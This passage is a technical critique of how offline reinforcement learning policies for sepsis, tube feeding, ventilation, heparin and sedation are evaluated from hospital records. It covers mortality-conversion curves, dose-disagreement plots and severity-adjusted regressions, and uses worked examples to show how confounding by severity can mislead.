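In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) first used the SARSA algorithm to predict, at each four-hour step, the return that would follow if clinicians continued the treatment. They labelled each step 1 if the patient eventually died in hospital and 0 otherwise, sorted the steps into bins by predicted return, and calculated the share labelled 1 in each bin. This gave a curve of mortality against return. To evaluate a new policy, they estimated its value by doubly robust estimation and read off the mortality at that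 point on the curve.

Take 300 imaginary patients, with one return each.

| Average return in bin | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The clinicians' average return is 0. At that return, the curve gives a mortality of 20%, which is the true death rate. A new policy with an estimated value of 1 lies halfway between the second and third bins, so its converted mortality is 15%.

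In Raghu and colleagues' test set of 3,580 patients, the doctors' value of 9.87 converted to a mortality rate of 13.9%, close to the actual 13.7%. The better of two learned policies had a value of 10.73, which converted to 11.2%, or 2.7 percentage points lower than the doctors' converted rate. The abstract's figure of "up to 3.6%" matches the gap between the upper end of the doctors' error margin and the lower end of the learned policy's.

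The reward in that study was +15 for survival and −15 for death, so the curve added little. Without discounting, a policy with mortality $m$ has a value of $15(1-2m)$, so $m$ can be calculated directly from the value. A curve seems more useful when the reward also includes measurements such as blood pressure or lactate, but the conversion then needs stronger assumptions.

### What the conversion assumes

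Let $c(g)$ be the share of recorded patients with return $g$ who died, and let $Y$ be 1 for a death and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, treat predicted and actual returns as the same. The conversion reports $c(V_r(\pi))$, but the mortality under the policy is

$$V_Y(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[P_\pi(Y=1\mid G_r)\right].$$

The two are equal if the curve is a straight line and patients with a given return would die as often under the new policy as under the clinicians.

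The straight-line relationship between return and mortality matters because the conversion uses only the average return. Suppose the three bins had 40, 12 and 8 deaths. Overall mortality would still be 20%, but the clinicians' average return of 0 would convert to 12%. Comparing the clinicians' converted mortality with their actual mortality can reveal this problem, but it can't show whether the conversion works for a new policy, whose returns may be spread differently.

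The other assumption, that raising a patient's return lowers their risk of death as the curve predicts, is harder to defend. Severe illness both lowers the return and makes death more likely, so the curve would slope downward even if changing the return had no effect on survival. Suppose the reward gives points for normal blood pressure, and a new policy raises every patient's return by 1 by giving more vasopressor, without saving anyone. The curve converts the policy's value to 15% mortality, but 60 of the 300 patients (20%) still die. The converted figure would still be 15% if the extra vasopressor killed ten more patients.

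In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), mortality fell steadily across twenty bins of predicted return. This supports the conclusion that, among patients treated by clinicians, a group with a higher predicted return has a lower expected mortality. It does not support the paper's conclusion that a policy with a higher value has a lower expected mortality. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports a correlation of −0.49 between its preferred method's predicted returns and mortality, stronger than for two rival methods. This is evidence that the method predicts deaths better, but a method can predict deaths well by recognising which patients are very ill.

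Because of discounting, a policy's value can also rise when patients are discharged earlier, even if no deaths are prevented. In the sepsis data of Gottesman and colleagues, who used the ±100 reward, a policy under which nobody died would be worth about 51 after discounting. But a model-based estimate reached 70, which would require zero deaths and stays of about seven steps. At lower values, a curve that converts value to mortality could show earlier discharges as prevented deaths.

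### Seven learned rewards for sepsis

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, used converted mortality to compare policies trained under seven rewards. Their data came from 14,012 MIMIC-III patients, of whom 14.5% died. None of the rewards has a term for death. Three basic rewards each track hourly changes in two measurements:

- organ failure, using SOFA and a shorter bedside version called quick SOFA;
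- shock, using mean blood pressure and lactate;
- oxygen and clotting, using the oxygen pressure in arterial blood and the time blood takes to clot.

A tree-based model had ranked the last two measurements as the most important for mortality. The other four rewards are combinations of the basic three. Yu and Huang set the weights in these combinations by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the clinicians' decisions. They then estimated each policy's value with a doubly robust estimator and converted it into a mortality rate.

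| Training reward | Estimated value | Converted mortality |
|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians) | −0.0294 | 14.5% ± 0.5% |
| Organ failure | −0.0284 | 14.5% ± 0.6% |
| Shock | −0.1800 | 17.2% ± 0.5% |
| Oxygen and clotting | −0.0253 | 14.7% ± 0.6% |
| Organ failure + shock | 0.0291 | 14.1% ± 0.6% |
| Organ failure + oxygen and clotting | 0.0365 | 13.9% ± 0.5% |
| Shock + oxygen and clotting | 0.2307 | 11.3% ± 0.4% |
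| All three | 0.1546 | 12.2% ± 0.4% |

The best policy's converted mortality is 3.2 points below the clinicians'. Yu and Huang also report that mortality rises by 1.9 to 5.9 points when they remove the oxygen and clotting measurements from the two best rewards, and they take this as confirmation that these measurements matter.

Whether the table supports this depends on which reward was used to calculate the values. The paper runs SARSA on 80% of the data and builds the curve from the other 20%. SARSA needs a reward, but the paper doesn't specify which of the seven it used, or whether it used the same one for every policy.

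The paper probably used a single curve to convert values into mortality rates. It plots only one, and all eight rows of the table lie within 0.6 points of a straight line from the worst policy to the best. The clinicians also have only one value, although they would normally have a different one under each reward. The oxygen-and-clotting policy has both a slightly higher value and a slightly higher mortality than the organ-failure policy, but a small bump in the curve could explain that.

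If Yu and Huang valued every policy under one reward, the values are comparable, but the ranking favours policies trained on that reward or a similar one, possibly including the winning policy. If they valued each policy under its own training reward, the values have different units, and a single curve can't convert them all to mortality rates. For example, halving the weights in the winning reward would leave the best policy unchanged but reduce its value to about 0.115. Judging by the neighbouring rows, its estimated mortality rate would then be roughly 12.8% instead of 11.3%.

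The learned policies also recommended about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than the clinicians gave. Because treatment would change so much, there is little reason to expect patients with a given return to die as often as they did in the records. The policy values may also be wrong, given how badly doubly robust estimates performed in Luo and colleagues' sepsis experiment.

### Feeding patients in intensive care

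Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the conversion to tube feeding in *DeepEN*. Their policy sets calories, protein and water every four hours, and they trained it on data from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. The study included 11,378 patients. The reward gives +15 for survival and −15 for death, plus smaller amounts for keeping blood glucose, phosphate and sodium near the middle of their target ranges. Nutrition acts slowly, so the reward uses glucose over the next 4 hours, phosphate 8 to 16 hours later and sodium 12 to 24 hours later.

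Tan, Chen and colleagues averaged the SARSA predictions over each recorded stay, sorted the stays into bins, and measured mortality in each bin. They compared their policy with the clinicians' policy, an imitation of the clinicians' policy, a policy based on feeding guidelines, and random choice.

| Policy | Estimated value | Converted mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 8.11 ± 0.18 | 22.8% ± 1.3% |
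| Random | 5.73 ± 0.93 | 28.7% ± 1.7% |
| Imitation | 8.17 ± 0.19 | 22.6% ± 1.3% |
| Guidelines | 7.52 ± 0.65 | 25.2% ± 1.4% |
| DeepEN | 9.48 ± 0.30 | 18.8% ± 1.0% |

These estimates pass some of the checks that Luo and colleagues' estimates failed. The imitation policy has nearly the same value as the clinicians, the random policy comes last, and the clinicians' converted mortality is close to the 22.5% who died in the test set. However, the mortality margins leave out some of the uncertainty in the values. The upper end of the guideline policy's value is 8.17, which converts to 22.6% mortality in the imitation row, but the lower end of the guideline policy's printed mortality margin is 23.8%.

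Tan, Chen and colleagues describe the returns as "an ordering and calibration signal" rather than direct predictions of probability, but they interpret the 4-point difference as about 40 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. A number of deaths can't be calculated from an ordering, and this ordering is by return, which includes intermediate rewards for blood chemistry. They scaled those rewards so that the total over a stay had a median size of about 3 points. DeepEN's lead over the clinicians is 1.37 points, so better blood chemistry could in principle account for all of it.

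They also converted the same values into the share of glucose, phosphate and sodium readings within range, and DeepEN ranked first on all three. This is weaker support than it seems, because mortality and these three outcomes all come from one estimated value per policy. If all four outcomes improve steadily as return rises, the policy with the highest value must rank first on all four. The conversion therefore cannot reveal a trade-off like the one between policies A and B, where one had fewer deaths and the other had more support-free days.

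Tan, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their data came from one hospital system and that they wrote the reward by hand. They found no other open dataset with enough detail on feeding to repeat the study, and they call for prospective testing before clinical use.

### Ventilator settings

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of curve in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*. They report mortality of 12.1% for their policy against 14.3% for the doctors in the multi-hospital eICU database, and 29.1% against 30.6% in MIMIC-IV. They label all four figures "observed mortality" in their table, although nobody had treated patients with the learned policy.

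The 14.3% mortality estimated for the doctors is also 3.9 points below the 18.2% hospital mortality that the study reports for its eICU patients. This gap is larger than the policy's apparent improvement of 2.2 points. The table gives a 95% interval of 12.07% to 12.13% for the policy's mortality in eICU, which is far too narrow to account for errors in the conversion.

### A separate curve for each reward

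When policies have different training rewards, researchers can value each policy under its own reward and give each reward its own curve. This solves the problem of units, because doubling a reward doubles both the policy's value and the returns along the curve, so the converted mortality stays the same.

Converting policy values into mortality rates doesn't solve the problem of shaping. Among the 300 patients, those in the lowest bin might have arrived the sickest and those in the highest bin the least sick. A shaping term based on severity could then subtract 2 points from the returns of the sickest group and add 2 to those of the least sick. The bins would have returns of −4, 0 and 4, with the same deaths as before. The new policy's value would still be 1, since the shaping terms average zero, but its converted mortality would be 17.5% instead of 15%. If shaping instead added 4 points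 for the sickest group and subtracted 4 for the least sick, the returns would be 2, 0 and −2, and the same policy would appear to raise mortality to 25%. All three rewards rank policies identically. Estimating deaths directly under each policy would avoid the problem, because shaping doesn't change who died.

DeepEN compares policies trained with different reward weights on blood chemistry, from 0, which leaves only survival, to 0.5. The converted mortality was 22.1% at a weight of 0, then 19.2%, 18.8%, 19.5%, 21.2% and 22.0% as the weight rose in steps of 0.1. Tan, Chen and colleagues chose 0.2, which had the lowest mortality, but don't say whether they valued all six policies under the same reward and converted the values with the same curve. If they valued every policy under the 0.2 reward, the policy trained on it had an advantage, and mortality would tend to rise on either side of 0.2,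 as it does here. If each weight had its own curve, the differences in mortality could come from the curves as well as the policies.

Using different curves to convert policy values into mortality rates can change a ranking even when the reward stays the same. In *Representation and Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Glycemic Control in Septic Patients*, Weng, Gao and colleagues (2017) trained policies to choose blood glucose targets, with a reward of +100 if the patient survived 90 days and −100 if the patient died. They described patients by their raw measurements and by 32 numbers that a neural network extracted from them, and built a separate curve for each description.

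| Description of patients | Clinicians' value | Clinicians' mortality | Learned policy's value | Learned policy's mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw measurements | 10.04 | 31.00% | 36.42 | 27.29% |
| Extracted numbers | 8.75 | 31.08% | 32.49 | 24.75% |

The policy with the lower value has the lower converted mortality. Between the clinicians and the learned policy, a ten-point increase in value corresponds to a drop in mortality of about 1.4 percentage points on the raw curve and 2.7 on the other. If the raw curve is roughly straight over that range, the second policy's value of 32.49 would convert to about 27.8% mortality, which is higher than the first policy's 27.29%. The paper's abstract reports only the larger reduction, from 31% to 24.7%.

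## Plots of dose disagreement against mortality

Researchers can compare policies more directly, without using policy values, by plotting mortality against the difference between the dose each patient received and the dose the policy would advise. Doctors vary in the doses they give, so some recorded patients happened to receive about the advised dose, while others received much more or much less. If mortality is lowest where the difference is zero, researchers infer that patients do best when doctors give the dose the policy advises.

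A plot of dose disagreement against mortality uses observed deaths and no reward function, so it can compare policies trained under different rewards. It also uses every patient, whereas importance sampling often relies on a handful. However, doctors choose doses according to how ill patients are, so patients whose doses were close to the policy's recommendations may have been healthier to begin with than patients whose doses were further away.

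### The sepsis plots of 2017

A related early plot comes from work on heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes how Nemati and colleagues plotted a model's predicted returns against how closely doctors' decisions matched the learned policy. The predicted returns were higher where the decisions matched, but this is circular because the policy consists of the treatments with the highest predicted returns.

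*Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, by Raghu and colleagues, used actual deaths instead. For every four-hour step, they took the difference between the recommended dose and the dose given. They then sorted the differences into bins and calculated how many of the steps in each bin belonged to patients who died in hospital. A patient with 18 steps counts 18 times, possibly in several bins.

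Raghu and colleagues plotted mortality against dose disagreement for two policies, both trained on the ±15 survival reward. One policy used patients' raw measurements and the other used a compressed version of them. For vasopressors, mortality was low near zero disagreement under both policies. For fluids, mortality dipped clearly at zero under the raw-measurement policy but fell as disagreement grew under the compressed-measurement policy, which Raghu and colleagues called weaker on fluids. Their converted mortality rates gave the opposite ranking, and the abstract mentions only those rates.

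Later that year, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu and colleagues grouped the timesteps by SOFA score. At scores from 5 to 15, mortality was lowest where the policy's dose matched the clinicians', which they took as a sign of the policy's "potential validity". This pattern did not hold above 15, and they advised against relying on the model for such patients. They left out scores below 5, where few patients died and mortality hardly varied with the dose.

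Splitting by SOFA score removes some of the difference in severity between patients. But the middle group covers almost half the scale, and a patient with a score of 14 is much more likely to receive high doses and to die than one with a score of 5.

### Why never treating looks good

Suppose a drug has no effect on anyone. Doctors give none to 100 mildly ill patients, 5% of whom die, and give dose 4, the highest level, to 100 severely ill patients, 40% of whom die. A policy of never giving the drug agrees with the doctors about every mild patient and disagrees by four levels about every severe one, so the plot shows mortality rising from 5% at no disagreement to 40% at four levels.

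| Policy | Mortality at a gap of 0 | Mortality at a gap of 4 | Mortality if doctors followed the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never give the drug | 5% | 40% | 22.5% |
| Always give dose 4 | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |

The plot makes one policy look excellent and the other disastrous, although the same 45 patients would die under both. If a policy copied the doctors exactly, its doses would never differ from theirs, so the plot would have no curve.

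A good policy can also look bad. Suppose dose 4 would reduce mortality among the mild patients from 5% to 2%. Always giving dose 4 would then be the better policy, with 21% mortality, but the plot would not change because no mild patient in the records received the drug.

Gottesman and colleagues found this problem in real sepsis records. The plot for their learned policy had the usual U shape, with the lowest mortality at zero dose disagreement. A policy that chose treatments at random and one that never treated anyone produced similar U shapes, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

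As in the example, the no-treatment policy's curve arises because the gap equals the dose given and sicker patients receive higher doses. The other two curves look similar because of how researchers usually group doses. Each of the four bands above zero contains a quarter of the nonzero doses, but a few doses are very large, so the typical doses in all but the top band are tiny on the scale of the plot. If a patient received 2,000 millilitres of fluid, recommending none gives a gap of 2,000 and recommending 100 gives a gap of 1,900. Unless a policy recommends the top band, its gaps are therefore almost the same as those of a policy that never treats.

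Bands of equal width would avoid this, but Gottesman and colleagues warn that nearly all the data would fall into the lowest few, leaving very little on the sickest patients. They recommend avoiding such plots and asking clinicians to check the policy.

### A random policy is a weak control

Some later studies include a random policy to check that the association is not an artefact. Tan, Chen and colleagues did this for their tube-feeding policy and found that deviation from the learned policy was associated with higher mortality even after adjustment, whereas deviation from the random policy was not.

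This is less reassuring than it sounds when researchers measure disagreement in dose levels. In the example, a random policy that chooses evenly among levels 0 to 4 differs from a dose of 0 by an average of

$$\frac{0+1+2+3+4}{5}=2$$

levels, and from a dose of 4 by the same amount. Mild and severe patients therefore have the same average gap, and the random policy shows no association with mortality. The never-treat policy still shows a difference of 35 percentage points, all of it due to severity.

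Gottesman and colleagues' random policy revealed the problem because they measured differences in actual doses, and most random recommendations are close to zero on that scale. When differences are measured in dose levels, a policy that always recommends the lowest level is a better control.

### Adjusting for severity

Adjustment means comparing patients who were equally ill. That is impossible in this example because patients with the same severity all received the same dose. Suppose instead that doctors had given dose 4 to 20 of the mild patients and nothing to 20 of the severe ones. The drug still has no effect, so the deaths are as follows.

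| | No drug | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild patients | 4 of 80 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Severe patients | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All patients | 12 of 100 (12%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

Never treating still looks 21 points better in the bottom row. Within each severity group the difference disappears, so adjustment gives the right answer.

Adjusting for severity on arrival works here because severity never changes. Suppose instead that 200 patients arrive equally ill and nobody receives the drug on the first day. By the second day, 100 have deteriorated. Doctors give those patients dose 4, and 40% die. The others receive nothing, and 5% die. Over the two days, the never-treat policy has an average gap of 2 for the patients who deteriorated and 0 for the rest, so agreement with it again appears to save lives. Adjusting for severity on arrival changes nothing, because it was the same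 for everyone. The 2026 regression by Tan and colleagues has this weakness because it adjusts only for baseline characteristics.

Adjusting for severity on the second day would correct this example, but it can introduce another error. If an early dose had prevented some patients from deteriorating, a comparison of patients who were equally ill on the second day would miss that benefit. Importance sampling handles changing severity by comparing the doses at each step, given the patient's condition then, but it results in a much smaller effective sample size.

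### Regression in heparin dosing

Lin, Stanley and colleagues (2018) applied regression to this problem in heparin dosing in *A Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient Approach to Medication Dosing and Surveillance*. Too little heparin allows clots, and too much causes bleeding. They used records of 2,598 patients from MIMIC and 2,310 from Emory University's hospitals. The reward for the MIMIC patients was close to 1 when a blood-clotting test result was between 60 and 100 seconds, and close to −1 otherwise. The reward for the Emory patients depended similarly on blood heparin level.

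Let $D_i$ be the recommended dose minus the dose given, averaged over patient $i$'s stay. Lin and colleagues sorted patients into fifths by $D_i$ and found the highest average reward in the middle fifth, which they describe as patients who received exactly the recommended dose. They acknowledge that these patients might simply have been healthier, so they also fitted

$$Y_i=\beta_0+\beta_1\,|D_i|+\boldsymbol\beta^{\top}X_i+\varepsilon_i ,$$

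where $Y_i$ is the patient's average reward and $X_i$ includes age, weight, SOFA score and some medical history. The coefficient $\beta_1$ was −0.124 in MIMIC and −0.020 at Emory, both statistically significant. Patients whose doses were further from the policy's had lower rewards, but this is the reward that the policy was trained to maximise, so the test is circular.

For the Emory patients, Lin and colleagues also used real complications as outcomes and kept the sign of $D_i$. Clots were more common in patients who received less heparin than the policy recommended (a coefficient of 0.0146), and bleeding was more common in those who received more (−0.0282). They conclude that following the policy would probably have improved outcomes.

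The complications don't depend on the reward, but the results would look much the same for a policy that ignored the patient. If a policy always recommends the same dose $c$, then $D_i=c-\bar a_i$, where $\bar a_i$ is the average dose given, and

$$\beta_0+\beta_1 D_i=(\beta_0+\beta_1 c)-\beta_1\bar a_i .$$

Changing $c$ alters only the constant. As long as less heparin goes with more clots and more heparin with more bleeding, every fixed dose produces the same pattern of signs, including a dose of zero or a lethal one. Dividing patients into fifths has a similar flaw. Raising every recommendation by the same amount would leave the same patients in the middle fifth, even if none of them had received a dose close to the recommended one.

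Averaging signed differences also lets errors cancel. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to Jeter and colleagues' criticism of the AI Clinician, makes this point about fluids. A patient who receives a litre too much and later a litre too little has an average gap of zero and appears to have followed the policy. According to the reply, adding up the absolute gaps gives a different result.

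### From judging one policy to comparing rewards

Tan and colleagues describe their regression as consistent with earlier work that compared reward formulations, and cite two papers, one of them by Lin and colleagues. Lin and colleagues used one form of reward for MIMIC and another for Emory because the hospitals monitored heparin with different tests. They did not compare policies trained under different rewards, so their paper is a precedent for the regression but not for using it to choose a reward.

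The other is *Reinforcement learning with balanced clinical reward for sepsis treatment* (2024), by Lu, Liu and colleagues, a different group from the one that measured dose frequencies in 2020. Its subject is closer to Tan and colleagues' question, and Tan and colleagues also cite it for the view that the reward largely determines how a policy behaves. Xu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lu and co-workers when they object that researchers choose the weights in hand-written rewards without systematic justification, and often weight the final outcome so heavily that it overshadows the intermediate rewards.

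Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) give a clearer example of comparing rewards by agreement in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*. They used 47,144 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV to train two policies that set hourly doses of painkillers and sedatives. The first policy's reward penalised only pain. The second's also penalised death within 30 days of discharge, with a penalty ten times that for a whole stay at maximum pain.

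Romero-Hernández and Camara calculated an agreement score for each test patient, equal to 1 minus the average gap between the recommended and recorded doses, with each drug's gap divided by the largest recorded dose. Agreement with the pain-only policy correlated positively with mortality (0.119), while agreement with the policy trained on both goals correlated negatively (−0.316). They suggest that including deaths after discharge in the reward could be critical for learning safer policies.

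The correlations can be compared across policies, unlike the policies' own values, but they don't adjust for severity. In the original example of 200 patients, agreement with the never-treat policy has a correlation of −0.42 with death, and agreement with the always-treat policy has one of +0.42. The difference is wider than for the sedation policies, even though neither the never-treat nor the always-treat policy changes anyone's chance of survival.

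Romero-Hernández and Camara traced the difference between their policies to how the policies respond to patients with many other illnesses. This may reflect a real difference in safety, but confounding would also produce it. If the policy trained on both goals departs from the doctors' doses mainly in these patients, who die more often anyway, agreement with that policy will correlate with survival. A reward can affect the correlation simply by changing which patients a policy would treat differently from the doctors.

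### Use as a descriptive screen

Romero-Hernández and Camara prefer simple measures based on the recorded data because, they say, no model can provably show what would have happened under different treatment. Raghu and colleagues warned that their off-policy estimates might be unreliable and used the plots to identify patients for whom the model should not be trusted. Tan and colleagues say their regression results are associations and should not be taken to show that a policy is optimal.

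*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) accepts that mortality should be lower where doctors and a good policy agree, but warns that higher mortality where they disagree is not evidence that the policy is valid. On this view, a plot can count against a policy but not in its favour. Even this gives the plots too much weight, because the always-treat policy in the example could be the better one and still have a plot that counts against it.

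Researchers have continued to treat a good curve as support for a policy. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, reports lower mortality where the gap between the clinicians' doses and the policy's is small, and infers that patients' survival could improve if clinicians acted on the policy.

Researchers have also excused curves that lack the expected V shape. *medDreamer* (2025) reports a V shape in every SOFA group except the highest, and suggests this may be because current treatment of very severe sepsis is known to be suboptimal. Raghu and colleagues had seen a similar exception and concluded that their model was weak for those patients. The *medDreamer* explanation is also hard to reconcile with the plot's logic. If doctors often treated the sickest patients badly and the policy recommended better doses, patients who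 happened to receive those doses should have done especially well.

The reply to Jeter and colleagues attributes differences between the AI Clinician's plots partly to sample size, since one dataset had 3,417 patients and the other had 80,257. It also says that doctors do not know whether giving less fluid is harmful in sepsis, and cites a trial that suggested a benefit from restricting fluids. That may explain why mortality did not always rise when patients received less fluid than the policy recommended, but it also weakens the case for recommending the extra fluid.

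The plots are more useful for finding where a policy departs from current practice, so that clinicians can review those cases. Researchers could plot patients' average SOFA score alongside mortality at each dose gap. If both curves rise with the gap, the patients were sicker where the policy and the doctors disagreed more, and their higher mortality may have nothing to do with the doses.

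## Sepsis policies compared by regression on shared outcomes

Lin and colleagues used regression to judge heparin policies one at a time. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Sequential Treatment Decision-Making* (Tan, See and Feng, 2026), the revised version of the sepsis paper by Tan, Chan and colleagues, uses it to compare policies trained under four rewards. Three are the standard survival, SOFA-lactate and NEWS2 rewards. Tan, See and Feng learned the fourth from discharge summaries, which hospital doctors write to sum up a patient's stay, and tested whether it produced a better policy than the other three.

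### From discharge summaries to a reward

The records came from MIMIC-IV and included only sepsis patients with a discharge summary and an intensive-care stay of between 12 hours and 21 days. This left 25,370 stays, and 15.3% of the patients died in hospital. Tan and colleagues note that these criteria may favour well-documented patients who did better than average.

A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave each summary a score for the course of the illness:

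| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a rapid decline that treatment might have changed |
| 2 | Death after a long or largely irreversible decline |
| 3 | Survival with severe unresolved complications |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

The model also gave a confidence between 0 and 1, which was meant to be low when a summary contained little about sepsis treatment.

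The scores then became preferences between pairs of patients, with the higher-scored stay preferred. A neural network assigns a reward to each four-hour step from 48 measurements and the two dose levels, and $R_i$ is the total for patient $i$'s stay. Training pushes the preferred patient's total above the other's. If patient $i$ scored $\Delta$ points more than patient $j$, and the confidences are $c_i$ and $c_j$, the pair adds

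$$\Delta\,c_i c_j\,\log\left(1+e^{\,m-(R_i-R_j)}\right),\qquad m=m_0+\alpha\Delta,$$

to the loss that training minimises, along with a penalty on large rewards. The margin $m$ is the lead that the preferred patient's total should have, and it grows with the difference in scores. So does the pair's weight. With both confidences at 0.9, a pair scored 5 and 1 has a weight of 3.24, while a pair scored 5 and 4 has a weight of 0.81. Finally, Tan and colleagues squeezed the reward for each step into the range from −1 to 1.

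The most heavily weighted pairs therefore compare patients who recovered well with patients who died. These patients usually differ in how ill they were on arrival as well as in how doctors treated them, and the pairing rule does not match them on severity.

When Tan and colleagues repeated the scoring, 92.2% of the scores were identical, and a clinician who reviewed 50 cases found the model's reasoning coherent. These checks suggest that the scores are stable and plausible, but they don't show that the scores measure how well doctors chose fluids and vasopressors. In the paper's printed example, a patient arrived with low blood pressure and low blood sugar, needed a vasopressor briefly, had two stents placed in diseased heart arteries, and went home. The model gave a 4 with a confidence of 0.92, citing the successful heart procedure and the quick end of vasopressor treatment. The excerpt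 mentions no infection. The reward network has no input for stents, so it can predict the 4 only from the patient's measurements and the doses of the two drugs.

Gottesman and colleagues found a related problem when their algorithm could decide only when to put patients on a breathing tube. It recommended the tube noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had learned to identify patients who needed more care and the tube was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared when the algorithm could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

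### One algorithm for four rewards

Tan and colleagues split the stays at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. They trained every policy with the same algorithm, a deep Q-network with conservative Q-learning, and the same network size, learning rate, discount factor and all other settings. Otherwise, a policy's advantage could have come from a larger network or a longer training run instead of the reward. Lu and colleagues' comparison of short-term and long-term rewards had this weakness because they changed the length of training along with the reward.

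The same training settings constrain policies differently when their rewards differ in scale. Conservative Q-learning minimises the squared error of its predicted returns plus a penalty, here weighted by 0.5, for valuing other treatments above the recorded one. Multiplying a reward by $k$ multiplies the squared error by about $k^2$ but the penalty by only about $k$. The penalty's relative influence is then about $1/k$ of what it was, so a policy trained on larger rewards can depart further from what doctors did. The learned reward is between $-1$ and $1$ at each step, while the survival reward ends with $+R$ or $-R$, and the paper doesn't give $R$. If $R$ was 100, as in the AI Clinician, the survival policy was probably much less tied to the clinicians' habits than the learned-reward policy. Rescaling the rewards so that their returns had a similar spread would have removed most of this difference.

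Two policies can also differ because of chance in training, as Lu and colleagues found when they restarted it. The regression treats each trained policy as fixed, so its confidence intervals do not include this variation.

### From dose gaps to a coefficient

The comparison starts with the treatment that a policy would have advised at each recorded step. Let $f_t$ and $v_t$ be the fluid and vasopressor levels the patient received, from 0 to 4, and let $f_t^\pi$ and $v_t^\pi$ be the levels the policy advises. The distance at that step is

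$$d_t=\sqrt{(f_t^\pi-f_t)^2+(v_t^\pi-v_t)^2}.$$

If the policy recommends fluid level 3 and no vasopressor, and doctors gave level 1 of each, the distance is $\sqrt{2^2+1^2}=2.24$. The largest possible distance is 5.66. The levels cover dose ranges of different widths. Moving from level 0 to level 1 can mean less than 50 millilitres of fluid in four hours, while level 4 covers everything above 520 millilitres, so 600 millilitres and 3 litres count as the same dose.

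Averaging $d_t$ over a patient's stay gives $D_i$. Tan and colleagues then standardised this average by subtracting its mean over all patients and dividing by its standard deviation $s$, and fitted a separate regression for each policy and outcome:

$$Y_i=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\frac{D_i-\bar D}{s}+\boldsymbol\beta^{\top}X_i+\varepsilon_i .$$

The covariates $X_i$ are age, SOFA score, lactate, mechanical ventilation, the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) and the Elixhauser index, which summarises a patient's other illnesses. For deaths, the regression is logistic, so the left side is the log-odds of dying.

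The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the difference in outcome associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in distance from the policy, among patients with the same covariates. A policy looks good if patients whose treatment was further from it died more often, had fewer support-free days and recovered more slowly. The calculation doesn't use the training reward, so it avoids comparing values on different scales.

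### The shared outcomes

Tan and colleagues used five kinds of outcome:

- *Hospital mortality* is death before leaving hospital.
- *Support-free days* are the days in the first week of intensive care on which the patient is alive and receives no vasopressor, mechanical ventilation or renal replacement therapy.
- *Time to shock resolution* is the time until a patient goes 12 hours without a vasopressor and without a mean blood pressure below 65 mmHg. It has a cap of 72 hours and leaves out patients who never had shock.
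- The *discharge score* runs from 7 for going home, through rehabilitation (5) and a skilled nursing facility (3), to 0 for hospice or death.
- *Treatment burden* is the average dose of each drug per step.

Time to shock resolution is measured from the start of sepsis in the main text, but from admission to intensive care in the supplement. The printed formula also doesn't require the patient to be alive, although the one for support-free days does. Read literally, it could count a patient who died in shock after ten hours as having recovered soon afterwards, since a dead patient receives no vasopressor and has no recorded blood pressure. The code may well handle such cases differently.

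### Results in the Boston data

These are the distance coefficients with their 95% intervals.

| Training reward | Mortality (log-odds) | Support-free days | Shock resolution (hours) | Discharge score | Fluid per step (ml) | Vasopressor per step (mcg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.48 (0.40, 0.55) | −0.84 (−0.90, −0.79) | 7.79 (7.05, 8.54) | −0.47 (−0.53, −0.41) | 60.74 (52.69, 68.80) | 4.86 (4.21, 5.50) |
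| SOFA-lactate | 0.50 (0.42, 0.58) | −0.64 (−0.70, −0.58) | 5.35 (4.58, 6.12) | −0.38 (−0.44, −0.32) | 16.83 (8.37, 25.28) | 3.80 (3.09, 4.51) |
| Survival | 0.50 (0.42, 0.58) | −0.62 (−0.68, −0.56) | 5.12 (4.36, 5.89) | −0.33 (−0.39, −0.27) | 17.75 (9.42, 26.07) | 3.57 (2.90, 4.25) |
| NEWS2 | 0.31 (0.24, 0.38) | −0.49 (−0.55, −0.43) | 6.46 (5.71, 7.22) | −0.30 (−0.36, −0.24) | 32.00 (23.85, 40.15) | 1.83 (1.14, 2.53) |
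| None (random policy) | −0.01 (−0.09, 0.06) | 0.21 (0.15, 0.26) | −4.17 (−4.84, −3.50) | 0.06 (0.01, 0.12) | 14.50 (7.06, 21.95) | 0.90 (0.33, 1.46) |

Each additional standard deviation of distance from the learned-reward policy is associated with about 62% higher odds of death ($e^{0.48}=1.62$), 0.84 fewer support-free days and nearly eight more hours of shock. The policy's coefficient for mortality is about the same as those of the SOFA-lactate and survival policies. Its coefficients for all other outcomes are the largest in magnitude, and its intervals for support-free days and fluids do not overlap those of the other policies.

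Tan and colleagues conclude that the learned reward matches the usual ones on survival and does better on recovery. They also say that the coefficients are associations, not causal effects, and should count as evidence of "clinical alignment rather than policy optimality".

### The random policy is not neutral

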